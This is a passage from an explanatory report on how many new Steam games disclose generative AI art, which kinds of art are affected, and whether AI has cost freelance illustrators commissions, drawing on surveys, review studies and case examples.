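| 2026, to 1 December | 29,554 | 12,311 | 42% | 17,243 |

Other counts for 2026 agree closely. By a Reddit user's count, 49.9% of new Steam games in October 2026 disclosed using generative AI, up from 26.4% a year earlier (reported in 松本, 2026, *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示*).

AI disclosure labels are most common on games that appear to sell few copies. Valve doesn't publish sales, so analysts use the number of reviews as a rough substitute. In the Reddit count, 47% of 2026 games with fewer than 10 reviews disclosed AI, compared with 14% of those with at least 1,000.

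### AI use by type of game art

We Love It's *AI Disclosures*, a live count by the company Totally Human Media, sorts developers' descriptions by type of content. Of the 17,797 labelled games released since the rule took effect, 65.9% used AI for 2D images, a category that combines characters, textures, backgrounds and concept art. The other percentages in the table are also shares of these games. The labels don't record who made the rest of the art, so the last column is inferred from the earlier evidence on precision and ownership.

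| Artwork | Reported AI use | Work most likely to stay with artists |
|---|---|---|
| Concept sketches | 5.2% mention brainstorming or prototyping, but the rule doesn't cover sketches that players never see | Settling on a style for the whole game |
| Character designs | Portraits and game figures, counted under 2D images | Main characters that recur in many poses or that the studio wants to own |
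| Icons and textures | 13.0% for interface art, with textures counted under 2D images | Large sets that have to match |
| Backgrounds | Scenery and pictures on walls, counted under 2D images | Scenes that players look at closely |
| 3D models | 5.5% | Most models that have to move |
| Animation | 2.2% | Nearly all of it |
| Store artwork | 29.0% for banners, logos and other promotional art | The main picture for a game with a marketing budget |

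Developers mention 2D images twelve times as often as 3D models, which fits the finding that generated models still need a lot of repair. The ratio overstates the difference, because many games have no 3D models. A low figure for AI doesn't mean that freelancers get the work, since many small developers buy ready-made 3D models or make their own. Among unreleased games with a label, 8.0% mention 3D models, so AI may be catching up in 3D.

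Store artwork is probably closest to a typical freelance commission, since it is often a single picture that has to look good at a small size. In the Reddit count, 8% of labelled games used AI only on the store page.

Players notice mistakes in characters. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) quotes a reviewer who complained of extra fingers and of eyes and tattoos that changed from panel to panel.

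*Three years of AI on Steam*, by fragwyz, compared the AI disclosures of 138 successful games, with at least 1,000 reviews each, and 400 unsuccessful ones, with fewer than 50. (3DM's *Steam游戏使用AI新调查 每三部就有一部但销量不对等* (2026) identifies fragwyz as the game producer Sulka Haro.) AI art appeared in 57% of the successful games' disclosures and 72% of the others'. The successful games were three times as likely to use AI for voices and translation. Developers with more money may keep artists and save on other things, though a game can also succeed because its art is better.

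### Chinese illustrators in 2023

Some of the first detailed reports of lost game commissions came from China. In April 2023, the news site Rest of World reported that Amber Yu, a freelance illustrator, had earned 3,000 to 7,000 yuan (about $430 to $1,000) for each promotional poster for a game. Companies had begun to generate posters themselves and sometimes offered Yu about a tenth of the old fee to fix them. An art studio in Chongqing had laid off five of its fifteen character illustrators.

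A recruiter in Hangzhou told Rest of World that illustrator jobs had fallen by about 70% in a year, and blamed regulation and the weak economy as well as AI. The Chinese government had approved no new games between July 2021 and April 2022, so studios would have ordered less art even without AI. The freeze can't easily explain the cut in Yu's fee, because the companies still wanted the posters. These are only a few interviews, but they describe lost jobs and lower fees three years before British illustrators reported the same on a larger scale.

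### Artists in the 2026 GDC survey

The Game Developers Conference surveyed more than 2,300 game workers for its *2026 State of the Game Industry* report. Of these workers, 36% use generative AI in their jobs, but the share is 30% at game studios and 58% at publishers, support firms and marketing agencies.

Few of the survey's respondents use AI to make art. Of those who use AI, 81% use it for research or brainstorming and 19% to generate assets, so about 7% of all respondents generate assets with AI. This is far below the share of new Steam games that disclose AI images, probably because the survey mostly reaches people at established companies. Only 8% of respondents were solo developers.

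Among the large groups, artists were the most hostile to generative AI. Of workers in visual and technical arts, 64% said it was bad for the industry, compared with 52% of all respondents. The overall share with that view was 18% in 2024 and 30% in 2025, but GDC changed the survey in 2026 and warns that comparisons with earlier years are difficult. GDC doesn't report how many artists use generative AI.

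Some artists had no say in whether they used AI. A senior artist in Ukraine wrote, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." A senior artist in Germany agreed with their employer's ban on AI tools. As in the survey of verified artists, employees may have less freedom than freelancers to refuse AI.

In the GDC survey, 28% of respondents had been laid off in the previous two years. When GDC asked people affected by layoffs what reasons their companies had given, 43% named restructuring and 6% named automation or AI. These answers don't suggest that AI caused most job losses at studios, but companies may prefer not to mention AI, and a studio can stop ordering from freelancers without laying anyone off.

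### Placeholders and false accusations

Clair Obscur: Expedition 33, a role-playing game by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, came out in April 2025 with a few AI-generated textures, which players found. Sandfall said they were placeholders for unfinished art and that it had replaced them within days. In December, the Indie Game Awards took back two prizes because, according to the organisers, the studio had told them it had used no generative AI.

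Pearl Abyss's Crimson Desert also used AI-generated placeholders and still sold millions of copies in 2026, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*. The game now has an AI label.

Neither case is good evidence that artists lost commissions. If an artist drew the final textures, the AI pictures only replaced the grey squares or borrowed photographs that developers have long used as placeholders. The controversy was mainly about honesty and what players believed they had bought.

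Players can also be wrong about whether a game uses AI. After the small role-playing game Shrine's Legacy came out in October 2025, reviewers accused its developer, Positive Concept Games, of using AI. The developer denied it and said the accusations had led to some of the game's negative reviews, according to Vice's *Steam Reviews Have a Serious AI Problem That Needs to Be Fixed*. Commissioning an illustrator therefore doesn't fully protect a studio from hostility towards AI. A cautious studio might ask the illustrator for sketches and layered files as proof that a person made the art.

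### Do players avoid games with AI?

Games that disclose AI use sell less on average. Burton's *AI in Games* (2025), a study for the data company Game Oracle, covered 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025 and used first-month reviews as a proxy for sales. Games that disclosed AI use got 4 reviews on average and the others got 7, according to Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less*. Comparing games with similar publishers, developer experience and genre, Burton estimated that disclosing games got about 53% fewer reviews. Established developers had the largest drop, and AI made no difference for weak games.

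Burton acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the gap, but calculates that it would have to nearly triple the odds of using AI and cut reviews by 22%. A small budget could plausibly do both, because a developer with no money is much more likely to generate the art and has less to spend on a trailer, advertising and testing. The study doesn't measure budgets, so the true effect of AI could be much smaller than 53%.

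Bazzaz and Cooper analysed 508,192 Steam reviews. Players recommended games with an AI label in 68.4% of reviews, compared with 86.3% for games tagged as procedurally generated, whose levels or worlds are built automatically from rules the developers wrote. That is a demanding comparison, because many popular games use procedural generation. Paid games with the AI label were recommended in 78.9% of reviews, and free ones in 50.1%.

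AI was mentioned in 4.7% of the reviews of labelled games, and about half of those reviews recommended the game. Excluding the reviews that mentioned AI raises the recommendation rate only to about 69%, so open objections to AI account for roughly one of the 18 percentage points between the two groups. Players may still dislike generated pictures without knowing or saying where they came from.

Smaller comparisons show the same pattern, but less strongly. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) reports how often words such as "AI", "stolen" and "lazy" appeared in negative reviews. The rate was 22% for labelled games and 17% for others, but the difference could be due to chance, and only 19 unlabelled games had enough negative reviews for the comparison. In the Reddit count, the average share of positive reviews was 77% for labelled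 games and 83% for others.

In *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, Madanamootoo and Alla (2026) found no penalty in reviews for labelled games. The median labelled game in their sample had 85.9% positive reviews, which they describe as typical for Steam. Madanamootoo co-founded a company that sells AI tools to game developers.

### When a commission pays for itself

Even a large penalty would matter little to most small developers, because their games earn so little. fragwyz estimates that the median game with at least one review brings in about $300 in total, before Steam takes 30%, and that 28% of games get no reviews.

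In the earlier example, twelve poses of a fox cost $640 to commission and $80 to generate, a difference of $560. If generated poses really did cut a game's sales by 53%, the developer would lose about 37 cents, after Steam's share, for every dollar of sales the game could have made with commissioned art. The commission would then pay for itself if the game could make about $1,500 in sales. If generated poses cut sales by only 10%, the game would have to make about $8,000. A game that needs $10,000 more for human art than for AI art would have to make about $27,000, even if AI art cut sales by 53%.

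Most games never get near these amounts, but large studios pass them easily. This agrees with Burton's finding that the penalty is greatest for established developers, and it gives those developers a commercial reason to keep commissioning art.

### Would the poorest clients have hired anyone?

A solo developer in Germany told GDC that AI could do anything too big for "a one-man-show with a few freelancers", and added, "It is worse to NOT make the game." By this account, AI does work the developer could never have paid for, while the few freelancers may still get work. Another solo developer, in Washington State, was running out of savings and said that competing without AI was impossible, but refused to put any AI output in the game.

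Jeremy Johnston published his detective game about a family tree, The Roottrees Are Dead, for free on the web in 2023, with pictures from Midjourney. For the paid version, released in January 2025, the developer Robin Ward hired the illustrator Henning Ludvigsen to redraw them. The AI pictures didn't take work from an illustrator, since the free game was made in spare time and had no art budget. They may even have led to the later commission by helping the free version find players.

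Such cases seem to be common, because the number of games without a label rose from 16,194 in 2024 to 17,243 in the first eleven months of 2026. That number should have fallen if AI had mostly replaced commissioned art in games that people would have made anyway.

The number of games released without an AI label also rose faster than before the disclosure rule. In GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, which counts slightly fewer games than SteamDB for most years, annual releases grew by about 1,250 a year between 2020 and 2023. At that rate, there would have been about 15,000 releases in 2025 and 16,300 in 2026. Without the labelled games, there were about 15,500 in 2025 and 18,100 so far in 2026. The labelled games therefore seem to be in addition to the usual growth.

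This evidence has two weaknesses. Some games without a label contain AI art that the developer didn't disclose. The number of unlabeled games could also hold steady while illustrators lost work, if developers who used to hire them switched to AI and newcomers, perhaps helped by AI coding tools, released games with art they drew themselves or got for free.

A game's low earnings don't prove that its developer would never have hired an artist, because developers pay for art before they know how a game will sell. In 2021, a developer hoping for a hit might have spent $400 on an image for the game's store page and lost the money. If the same developer now generates the image, an illustrator loses a commission, even though the game would have failed either way.

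AI art most likely replaced paid commissions in the successful games. By fragwyz's method, 1,000 reviews correspond to about 30,000 copies sold, so these developers could have paid for art, or at least for later additions to it. Around 80 of the 138 successful labelled games disclosed AI art. That is a small number over three years, but some of those games may have needed hundreds of pictures each.

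Other small developers probably used AI in place of something cheaper than a commission. Before 2022, a developer without money could buy a pack of ready-made icons for a few dollars, use free pictures or make their own art without much skill. AI competes most directly with the sellers of those packs, as it does with stock photographers.

Players don't always accept a lack of money as an excuse for using AI art. One reviewer quoted by Bazzaz and Cooper wrote, "If you can't pay artists you don't deserve my support." But refusing to buy such a game brings illustrators work only if the developer has money to pay them.

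Game credits could help settle this question, since they often name the artists. Researchers could take developers who released games both before 2022 and after 2024 and count how many credited a freelance illustrator on the earlier game and disclosed AI art on the later one. Each of those developers would be a known client who had stopped paying for at least some of the work.
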